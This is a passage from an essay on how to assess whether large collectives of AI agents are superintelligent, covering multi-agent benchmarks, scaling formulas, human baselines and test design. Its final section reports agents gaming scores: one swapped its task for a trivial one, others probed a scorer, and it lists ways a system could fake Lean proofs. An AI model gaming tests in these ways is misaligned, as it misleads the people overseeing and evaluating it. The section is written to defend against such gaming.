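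Their error analysis suggests that teams can still answer some questions a single agent misses. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 correctly both as a single agent and as the sequential team. Only the single agent was right on another 124, and only the team on another 72. Choosing perfectly between the two would have raised accuracy from the single agent's 33 per cent to 39 per cent. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed and sometimes away from the question.

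### Tasks that require action

Questions with short answers leave out most of what people want agents to do. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared agents that use tools and respond to what happens. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The four kinds of team amount to a test by removal:

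- Independent agents cannot communicate, and a final step joins their outputs.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work.
- A decentralised team has no orchestrator, and every member can talk to every other.
- A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and conversations between members.

The changes in this table are relative, so a rise from 31.8 to 34.7 per cent appears as +9.2 per cent.

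| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
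| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Over all six tasks, teams were 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, but this average obscures important differences between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent tended to run out of turns before it had gathered enough information. In Minecraft, making a certain kind of wall takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, leaving only the third to do necessary work.

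The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per trial, but they also say teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. That range matches the ratios of turns (for example, 44.3 for the hybrid team to 7.2 for the single agent), so it may describe turns rather than tokens. If the teams did use more tokens, some of their gain on the financial task came from the extra tokens, and their Minecraft result is even worse than it appears.

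The independent teams were also a weak version of the independent copies in the procedure, because the final step combined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Their poor results therefore do not show that copies with a good checker would do badly.

The best-known finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This fits the software and Minecraft results, but not the small gain on office tasks. Kim and colleagues call it their most robust result. However, their statistical model tests it directly through the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, and that interaction was no longer significant once they accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The single agent's score by itself stayed significant, but that may show only that tasks that are easy for one agent are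 also easy for teams. The threshold is a reasonable first guess for choosing a set-up, but weak evidence of a general law.

This work also reports that independent agents "amplified errors" 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra computing caused by coordination failures. Teams got tasks wrong only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent did.

An orchestrator appeared to catch some mistakes. Single agents forgot or ignored earlier information in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases, and centralised teams did so in 8.3 per cent. Hybrid teams had more ways to fail because they had more channels of communication. Their members misread messages or clashed over tasks in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised teams.

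### Groups of up to 256 agents

Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine members. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested groups of 4 to 256 agents in more than 25,000 runs. The agents worked on invented business tasks, and another AI model scored the results.

The most successful groups worked in a fixed order. Each agent read everything earlier agents had finished, chose its own role, and could choose to contribute nothing. With 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, this method scored 0.875 on a scale from 0.25 to 1, compared with 0.767 when one agent assigned the roles. In a smaller trial with a different model, it scored 0.724, while groups whose agents all decided at the same time scored 0.503. Agents in those groups often duplicated one another's roles.

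Dochkina presents this as a success for self-organisation. But a row of identical agents, each reading all the work so far and adding to it, is very close to one agent working in 16 stages. The experiment had no single-agent baseline, so it can't show whether the agents did better than one agent working this way would have. Tran and Kiela's results make it plausible that self-organisation added nothing.

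Increasing the group from 64 to 256 agents brought no measurable improvement, although it cost 4.6 times as much. About 45 per cent of the agents in the largest groups did nothing. However, the tasks were the easiest of four levels, and the groups of 64 already scored 0.964 out of 1, so a larger group had almost no room to do better. The result therefore does not establish that large groups are useless. Testing 256 agents on the hardest level, where groups of 32 and 64 averaged 0.614, would have been much more informative.

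### Ord's estimate of speed and cost

Ord's analysis of swarms, as people often call large groups of agents, separates the time a job takes from its total cost. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes how he applies $\lambda$, which measures how well work divides in the equation for research progress. If $n$ agents together work $n^{\lambda}$ times as fast as one, then

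$$\text{speed-up}=n^{\lambda},\qquad \frac{\text{cost with }n\text{ agents}}{\text{cost with one agent}}=n^{1-\lambda}$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, ten agents finish in a tenth of the time for the same total cost. When it is 0, they take as long as one agent and cost ten times as much. Ord puts $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as economists find for human teams.

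| Number of agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Cost if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Cost if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 631 times | 16 times |

If this range held for the 10,000 copies, a job that takes one copy 30 days would take the collective between 68 minutes and about 7 hours, at 16 to 100 times the cost. This is a long extrapolation, and the speedup would be much smaller for a job whose steps must be done in order. Under the formula, the choice of budget decides the comparison whenever $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, because the swarm does more work than a single agent in the same time but less for the same money.

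Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

### Whether teams can do more or only do it faster

Ord's formula describes jobs that a single agent would eventually finish. A collective would matter more if it could also do things that a single agent never could, even with unlimited time.

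In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. By Ord's range, a single agent might have needed only one to six years, because it would have avoided much duplication, if it could have found the solution at all. Nobody ran a single agent for comparison. Noam Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that testing this was too expensive. He gave most of the credit to the model, saying he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

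In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents increase speed much more readily than ability. He compares different rates of diminishing returns. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes 4 times as many agents. If it grows as the number raised to the power 0.1, doubling it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output. Naam interprets the existing experiments on hard problems as showing logarithmic returns or worse, and thinks even a billion copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs.

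Ord contrasts this with a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, which assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Ord's range would give only 1.4 to 1.6 times. The figures measure different things, since Ord's is for present swarms and Chan's is for effective labour in AI research. Still, anyone who expects vast numbers of agents to cause an intelligence explosion should explain the gap.

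Naam's conclusion depends on few experiments, as he admits, and most of them used agents with little or no training in working together. Brown says that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Incoming messages seemed to disrupt the reasoning of earlier models, which had been trained to reason alone. A value of $\lambda$ measured on those models could soon be out of date.

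According to Understanding AI, however, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found in September 2026 that teams outscored individual agents on certain benchmarks, even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team reached the end. The teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. A result like this would show a real gain in ability, but it covers only a few examples.

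### Mixed models and better harnesses

The assessor should compare a multi-model system with its best member, given the whole budget, and with a group of copies of that member. Both are harder baselines than a single agent chosen at random. In a small trial by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models scored on average 12.6 points below teams made up only of the strong model. Decentralised mixtures were 2 points better, mostly because of the stronger member. With Anthropic's models, however, a weak orchestrator directing strong workers scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 for an all-strong team, so the best model is not always best used as the orchestrator.

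A lead gained by combining models can disappear quickly. In February 2026, Johan Land's system, which combined several models, scored 72.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, but a system from a single developer soon passed it. Land's score is good evidence that the combination worked well at the time. It is much weaker evidence that combining models gives a lasting advantage, since the next model may do alone what several older ones did together.

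Changing the harness can have a larger effect than changing the team. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

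The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable software. The two scores are 37 points apart but come from the same weights. If the assessor had given a collective the better harness and a single agent the standard one, she could have mistaken this whole difference for the benefit of coordination.

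### A measure of group synergy

Christoph Riedl has proposed a different kind of test, which uses information theory to look for signs that a group is more than the sum of its parts. It measures how the members' behaviour fits together, so it doesn't need a single-agent run for comparison.

Suppose two agents each hold a secret number, 0 or 1, chosen by tossing a coin, and an alarm sounds if the numbers differ. Someone who knows only one of the numbers learns nothing about the alarm, because the chance is still 50 per cent. Someone who knows both can predict it perfectly. In the notation used for messages and answers,

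$$I(X_1;Y)=0,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=0,\qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y)=1\text{ bit}$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the numbers and $Y$ is the alarm. The whole bit of information is synergy, because it belongs to the pair and to neither member. If both agents instead held the same number and the alarm sounded whenever it was 1, each would carry the full bit alone. That is redundancy, and it is what one would expect from copies that all think alike.

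Applied to a working group, the test measures whether the members' states predict what the group does next better together than separately. An assessor could record what each copy proposes in every round and check whether the combined proposals predict the next plan better than the individual ones do. She should repeat the calculation after shuffling the records between unrelated runs, because with many agents and little data, some apparent synergy will arise by chance.

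Synergy doesn't have to be useful. A committee could have a lot of it if its members cancelled out one another's good ideas in a complicated way. A group could also do excellent work with very little synergy, for instance by dividing a thousand separate translations among its members. Riedl's approach can therefore help explain a gain seen in an equal-budget comparison, but it can't replace the comparison.

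### Errors that make a group look better or worse than it is

Several mistakes leave traces that the assessor can look for:

| Mistake | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The collective spent more | The single agent catches up when its budget rises |
| The single agent stopped early | It used far fewer tokens than its limit allowed |
| The tasks were too easy | Every set-up scores close to full marks |
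| The collective got credit for any right answer among its members' attempts | Its score falls when it must submit only one |
| The AI judge preferred long answers | Scores rise with length, but not on tasks with answers that a program can check |
| There were too few tasks | The ranking changes when she repeats the test with new ones |
| The models had seen the questions in training | Scores change when she rewords them |

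The effects of small samples and question wording are easy to underestimate. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks for each combination in their software and command-line tests, so each score had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. When Tran and Kiela had a model thoroughly reword their questions, a single Gemini agent's accuracy rose from 33.1 to 35.8 per cent, a change about as large as many of the differences between teams.

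Per-agent figures can also mislead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that groups building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members, but their total use kept rising as they grew. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens and each of eight agents uses 50,000, use per agent has halved but total use has quadrupled. The assessor should ask how many tokens the whole group used to produce a finished result of the same quality.

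### Which tasks gain and which lose

Teams do best when a job has parts that agents can work on separately and combine at the end, as in the financial research. They are also promising on long projects with checks along the way, on urgent work where speed justifies the cost, and on material too large or too unreliable for one agent to use well.

Teams of agents do worst on short chains of dependent steps, like crafting an item in Minecraft. They also add little or nothing when a single agent can read and reason through everything relevant at once, or already succeeds most of the time. Their effect is less certain on jobs that require many tools. Kim and colleagues' statistical model suggests that teams use tools inefficiently, yet a decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, which had 16 tools, the most of any benchmark.

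Most of this evidence comes from groups of fewer than ten, so the assessor can't apply it directly to 10,000 copies. She also can't wait 27 years for one copy to use the resources that 10,000 copies use in a day. She could run 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies on the same projects and record how success, cost and time change at each step. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends judging growth by how much an additional agent contributes after accounting for resources, and she can judge each tenfold increase the same way. If going from 100 to 1,000 copies raises the success rate by only one percentage point, she has little reason to expect much from going to 10,000.

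She can still run one full-size comparison, between 10,000 copies that can communicate and 10,000 that cannot. Both groups cost the same per day and finish at the same time. If the connected copies solve problems that the isolated ones do not, even when a reliable checker picks the best of the isolated copies' answers, the difference comes from working together.

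## Choosing the human standard and the tests

A collective may solve problems that its copies cannot solve alone and still fall far short of superintelligence. Whether it counts as superintelligent depends on which humans it has to outperform and across how wide a range of tasks.

### Individuals, teams and organisations

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023), the best-known scale of AI ability, compares systems with individual people. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces its six levels, which run from no AI at Level 0 to superhuman AI at Level 5. A Level 4 system is at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a Level 5 system outperforms every human. The scale rates generality separately from ability, so AlphaGo counts as a narrow system at Level 4.

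This standard is demanding for a single model but too easy for a collective, because it compares thousands of workers with one. Suppose the task is to translate 10,000 books in a week, and a good human translator needs ten weeks for one book. 10,000 copies of a model, each working ten times as fast as she does, would finish on time, and no single human could come close. But an agency with 100,000 ordinary translators could do the same job, so the result mainly shows that the collective is large.

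On a small task, the same collective might lose to the best individual. Its members are only expert-level, so a chess champion or a great poet could beat it at work that can't be split up. An assessor who used the individual standard could therefore get almost any result she wanted by choosing larger or smaller tasks.

A team of experts is a somewhat better comparison, and Chojecki's top level uses one. The great advantage of a team is that an assessor can hire twelve specialists for three months and give them the same project as the AI. But twelve people are a tiny group beside 10,000 fast copies, so beating them would not settle whether the collective is superintelligent, although losing to them would be good evidence that it is not.

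Genewein and colleagues use large organisations as the human standard, partly to avoid having to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives. They require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to finish in about a tenth of the time or less. The experts are hypothetical, and their performance is the best that a group recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. In a chess match, for example, the group can let the world champion play. This answers the objection that real companies are bad at tasks that cannot be divided.

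The experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard would keep rising, since people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and then no system could beat them.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, which they call human obsolescence. A system would meet it if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. They reject this definition partly because it may be much harder to meet, since people might keep adding something useful to systems that are already far more capable than any human organisation. It also makes it easy to conclude, wrongly, that people would have no role left, although somebody would still have to decide what the work is for.

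Human obsolescence is much easier to test, because an assessor can add 200 experts to the collective and see whether its results improve, instead of assembling tens of thousands of them for a decade. The experts would have to be able to overrule the system, because otherwise a system that ignored good advice would pass. An improvement would not rule out superintelligence on the organisational standard, but it would show which tasks to examine more closely.

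### The arithmetic of expert-years

Suppose the assessor takes "tens of thousands" to mean 30,000. The organisation then does 300,000 expert-years of work in its ten years, and the collective has one year to match that. Its 10,000 copies work at ten times human speed, so they supply 100,000 expert-years if they keep human working hours, which is a third of what they need. If they run for all 168 hours of the week while the humans work 40, they supply 4.2 times as much, or 420,000 expert-years, and pass.

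The size of the organisation matters just as much. The collective running all week would match 42,000 experts but fall well short of 90,000, and both numbers are "tens of thousands". The assessor should therefore set the number of experts and the working hours before calculating anything.

This count also assumes that each extra worker adds as much as the last. Ord's formula for swarms allows for duplication. If $n$ workers each have speed $s$, the group gets through as much in a year as one human expert would in

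$$s\,n^{\lambda}\ \text{years}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how well the work divides. The table compares the two sides, in years of work by a single expert.

| Assumption | Organisation, ten years | Collective, one year of 40-hour weeks | Collective, one year without breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour simply adds up | 300,000 | 100,000 | 420,000 |
| λ = 0.6 for both | 4,860 | 2,510 | 10,550 |
| λ = 0.6 for people, 0.5 for copies | 4,860 | 1,000 | 4,200 |

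If both groups are equally prone to duplicating work, the collective does relatively better, because much of its labour comes from speed, and one fast worker does not duplicate their own work. But if the copies have many of the same ideas, so that dividing work among them is slightly less effective than dividing it among the humans, the collective falls short even if it runs all week. Nobody knows $\lambda$ for groups of this size to within 0.1, so we cannot settle the comparison by calculation.

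It also doesn't measure whether the copies can form the ideas a problem requires. If none of them would ever form a necessary concept, 420,000 expert-years of their labour may achieve no more than one. Some work also can't go ten times faster for anyone, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for three years. The assessor should therefore either leave waiting time out of the comparison or choose projects without much of it.

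An assessor cannot run the human side of this comparison, so she has to estimate it. Real research fields offer some guidance, because several employed tens of thousands of people from 2010 to 2020. But she cannot test the collective on the problems those fields solved, because the solutions are in its training data. A model trained only on text from before 2010 would avoid this, but it would be a different model, and probably a weaker one, because it would have much less to learn from. It is more practical to use unsolved problems and ask specialists, before the test, how far they think such an organisation would get. Their forecasts will be rough, but the specialists will not be able to adjust them to fit the result.

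### How many kinds of task

A superintelligence has to beat this standard across nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody can test them all. Psychologists have the same problem with people. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, so psychologists can summarise many scores in one general factor.

Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in human groups, in a paper in *Science* in 2010. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and had each group do a variety of tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The researchers then fitted a model of roughly this form:

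$$x_{ij}=a_j\,c_i+e_{ij}$$

- $x_{ij}$ is group $i$'s score on task $j$, relative to the other groups.
- $c_i$ is the group's general ability.
- $a_j$ is how strongly the task depends on that ability.
- $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including luck.

In their first study, this factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next most important factor for 18 per cent. A group's $c$ also predicted how well it later played checkers against a computer, and did so better than its members' average or highest intelligence.

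The 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. If every pair of five tasks has the same correlation $r$ between scores, the first factor accounts for $(1+4r)/5$ of the variation. This is 20 per cent even when the scores are uncorrelated, and 43 per cent corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.29.

In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the published data and argued that they did not support a general factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that groups differ in general ability, but in their three studies the members' own IQs explained about 80 per cent of the differences. In 2021, Riedl and colleagues published a larger analysis of more than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor, and found that the way members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. On balance the factor seems real but modest, and researchers still dispute how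 much of it comes from the group rather than from its members' individual abilities.

No one has established an equivalent factor for groups of AI agents. To look for one, an assessor would need to give the same tasks to several hundred groups that differ in size and organisation. The groups should all run the same model, because otherwise the factor might only reflect which groups had the best one. Kim and colleagues found in their experiments that the best form of organisation changed from task to task, which is some reason to doubt that a strong factor would appear.

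Even a strong factor would be of limited use here, because it ranks groups against one another rather than against humans. A high rank also would not show that a group can do kinds of tasks it was never given.

A profile is more informative than a single number. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system gets a separate score for each family of tasks, and that score is its worst result on any set of tests in the family:

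$$F_f(\pi)=\inf_{\mathcal{B}\in\mathcal{B}_f}F(\pi,\mathcal{B})$$

Here $\pi$ is the system, $\mathcal{B}_f$ is the collection of test sets for family $f$, and $F(\pi,\mathcal{B})$ is the system's score on one of those test sets with fixed resources. If a collective scores 0.97 on drafting contracts, 0.93 on tax law and 0.55 on courtroom strategy, its score for law is 0.55. An average of 0.82 would hide the weakness. But one badly written test can ruin the score for a whole family. Adding tests can lower a score but never raise it, so two systems' scores are comparable only if both systems have taken the same tests.

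The assessor also has to decide which families to include. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on "Levels of AGI", proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. A list like this makes it harder to pick only tasks that are easy to score. But a list of human abilities may leave out things people can hardly do at all, such as keeping track of a million documents at once.

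She can then draw 60 families at random from the list. If the collective beats the standard in all 60, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it would do so in at least 95 per cent of the families on the list, because a system with a lower success rate would pass all 60 less than 5 per cent of the time. Testing 60 families against a standard this high is a lot of work, but six or seven would be far too few to support a claim about nearly all tasks.

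### Tests that the strongest systems have not outgrown

A fixed test with known answers eventually stops distinguishing the strongest systems, because they all get nearly everything right. METR's time horizons have a similar problem. METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

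A model's time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. If a model completes nearly every task in a set, its time horizon is longer than the tasks themselves, and the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve and on a few of the longest tasks. If there are only five such tasks, and one system completes three while another completes four, their estimates might differ by many hours, but the difference could easily be luck. Time horizons still describe how AI has progressed up to the length of the longest tasks, but they can't rank the systems that matter for assessing superintelligence.

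Unsolved problems are more useful. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 open questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time.

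Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247, and four other leading models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
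|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every recorded solution to the last three problems cost more than the $300 limit, so a limit of $700 could have raised the official score from two to as many as five. The other 63 problems remained unsolved, even though Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

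As of its 29 October update, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a single OpenAI release. Published solutions will probably enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI's remedy is to compare models only on problems that were still open when the models' training ended, but the number of such problems will shrink as more are solved.

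The scores may also understate a system's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled one of Erdős's conjectures, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it had to derive an established result that Lean's library did not contain.

To use this test on the 10,000 copies, the assessor would have to raise the budget, since $300 gives each copy three cents. She might allow the collective $300,000 for each problem, and allow the same for a single agent and for a group of isolated copies. She would also need a forecast of how many of the 68 problems 30,000 mathematicians would solve if they worked together for ten years. Mathematicians had not solved any by August 2026, but a group that size would presumably solve some. If specialists forecast 15 and the collective solved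 5, it would fall short of the standard, even though solving 5 would be remarkable.

Other tests of this kind use problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a graph with unusual properties. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that most open problems call for a general proof, so they do not fit this format. The tests may also include impossible tasks. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems in an earlier set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system might score only 60 per cent.

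Contests between systems have no maximum score at all. Under the Elo system, which chess players use, a system with rating $R_A$ should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

per game against one with rating $R_B$, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points means an average of about 0.91. The assessor could hold contests in negotiation, legal argument, or attacking and defending computer networks. The difficulty is linking the ratings to people once no human can win a game. She could have human teams play weaker systems and have those play stronger ones, but the chain would break if a strong system beat other AIs by a trick that would never work on people.

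Long projects test planning, memory and recovery from mistakes, which short problems mostly leave out. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. An assessor can check a project like that by running the software, and can ask experienced teams how long they would have needed. Few projects outside software are as easy to judge. For a new school system or a theory of ageing, she would need experts to assess the work without knowing who did it, and might have to wait years for the outcome.

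Work with other people and AI systems raises a different problem, because they react to what a system does. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that make phantom bookings to secure restaurant tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people end up without a table even though many tables in the city are empty. Each system does what its designers asked, and it would score very well on a test where the restaurants' behaviour didn't change. The paper calls this kind of optimisation self-undermining, because the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the sooner they change it.

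Trivedi and colleagues therefore want tests in which the other parties adapt. The assessor could have the collective run a shipping company in a simulated market for fifty rounds, with human teams and other AI systems free to change their strategies after each one. If the collective leads easily in the first ten rounds and comes last in the final ten, it has learned to exploit a fixed market but not to compete when others adapt. The assessor should repeat the simulation several times, because small differences at the start may lead the same participants to very different outcomes.

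Genewein and colleagues reply that a universal measure of intelligence includes every computable cooperative task, so a system that maximised it would not have this weakness. They agree that actual tests are mostly static and that building cooperative systems will take more careful training and evaluation. Managing, negotiating and teaching are cognitive tasks, so a system that fails at them whenever other people adapt does not exceed humans at nearly everything. Both papers are compatible with this conclusion.

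### OpenAI's mathematics release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claims that 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. That would be about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems it tried.

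This is strong evidence of depth in mathematics, even if many of the results turn out to need repairs. One result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human who had proved it would get "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour for young mathematicians. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists the work on this problem among the exceptions to the fixed procedure behind most of the results, so the 6 per cent is a poor guide to how often the model could do something comparable.

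Mathematicians have not finished checking the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had proofs in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or correctable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

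A proof in Lean removes most doubts about the logic, but somebody still has to check that the code proves the claimed result. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the formalised results. The check matters because OpenAI's earlier Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the written proof, according to a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports this finding, and adds that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

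An announcement can also claim more than the proof shows. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If that is right, the announcement would be misleading even if a computer had verified every line of the proof.

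The release is not evidence about collectives. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000, which they consider too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents.

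The release is not evidence of generality either, although its results come from many branches of mathematics. They are all proofs or counterexamples, which are unusually easy to check, so developers can train models on this work more readily than on most other kinds. Success at it does not show that the model could run a hospital, settle a strike or write a good novel. An assessor should count the whole release as one family of tasks, or at most a few.

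Even within mathematics, the model's abilities seem uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the manuscripts as AI slop, and a mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that as a journal editor he would have binned one because it was so hard to follow. Explaining a proof to other experts is also a cognitive task, and good mathematicians do it better than the model did in these manuscripts. It also took outside researchers to recognise, in December, that one of the proofs settles a harder problem than the one OpenAI had set, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*.

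It is harder to say whether the model forms new concepts. Scientific American reported in August that the key step in an earlier OpenAI result, on a question about groups, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Much good human mathematics also combines existing ideas, but if all 372 results did only that, an assessor could learn little from the release about problems that need new concepts.

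### When a group exploits the scoring

High scores can also come from faults in the scoring, and a group is more likely to find these faults than a single agent is. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing that it can edit the file in which the test records its results. A single agent would almost certainly miss the fault. With 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one notices is 99.995 per cent, and that agent can alert the rest within seconds through a shared file store.

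At the simulated mathematics conference, one agent swapped its problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread to others. OpenAI's agents went further in July 2026 and spent days working together to find out how a scorer operated. In both cases, communication made the agents better at getting high scores without making them better at the task. Comparing connected and isolated copies on an equal budget would not reveal this, because the connected copies would score higher.

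The proof checker for FrontierMath Erdős shows what a careful defence involves. Adamczewski and Bloom list several ways in which a system could fake a proof:

- It could prove a statement that merely resembles the conjecture. The checker compares the statement with its own copy, and the two must be identical.
- It could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. The checker also compares every definition that the statement depends on.
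- It could assume the result, either openly or by leaving a gap that Lean fills provisionally. The checker allows only Lean's three standard axioms.
- It could tamper with its own copy of Lean. Only the text of the proof leaves the machine on which the system works, and a clean copy of Lean checks it on another.

The swapped problem at the conference would have failed the first of these comparisons. Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean, though, and a panel of human judges or an AI model is much easier to fool. The assessor can take several precautions with any kind of task:

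1. **Include some impossible tasks.** If the collective passes a task that has no valid solution, the scoring is faulty. In Lean, she can look for a conjecture that the collective has apparently both proved and disproved.
2. **Keep the scorer out of reach.** No agent should be able to write to the machine that holds the official tasks and results, directly or through another agent.
3. **Look for sudden jumps.** If hundreds of copies begin to pass on the same afternoon, they may have found a better method or a bug. Their messages from just before the jump will often show which.
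4. **Score a sample again in a different way.** Experts could examine 50 of the successful projects without seeing the original marks.
5. **Give the agents a way to report faults, and read the reports.** Some agents may object to cheating, as they did at the conference.

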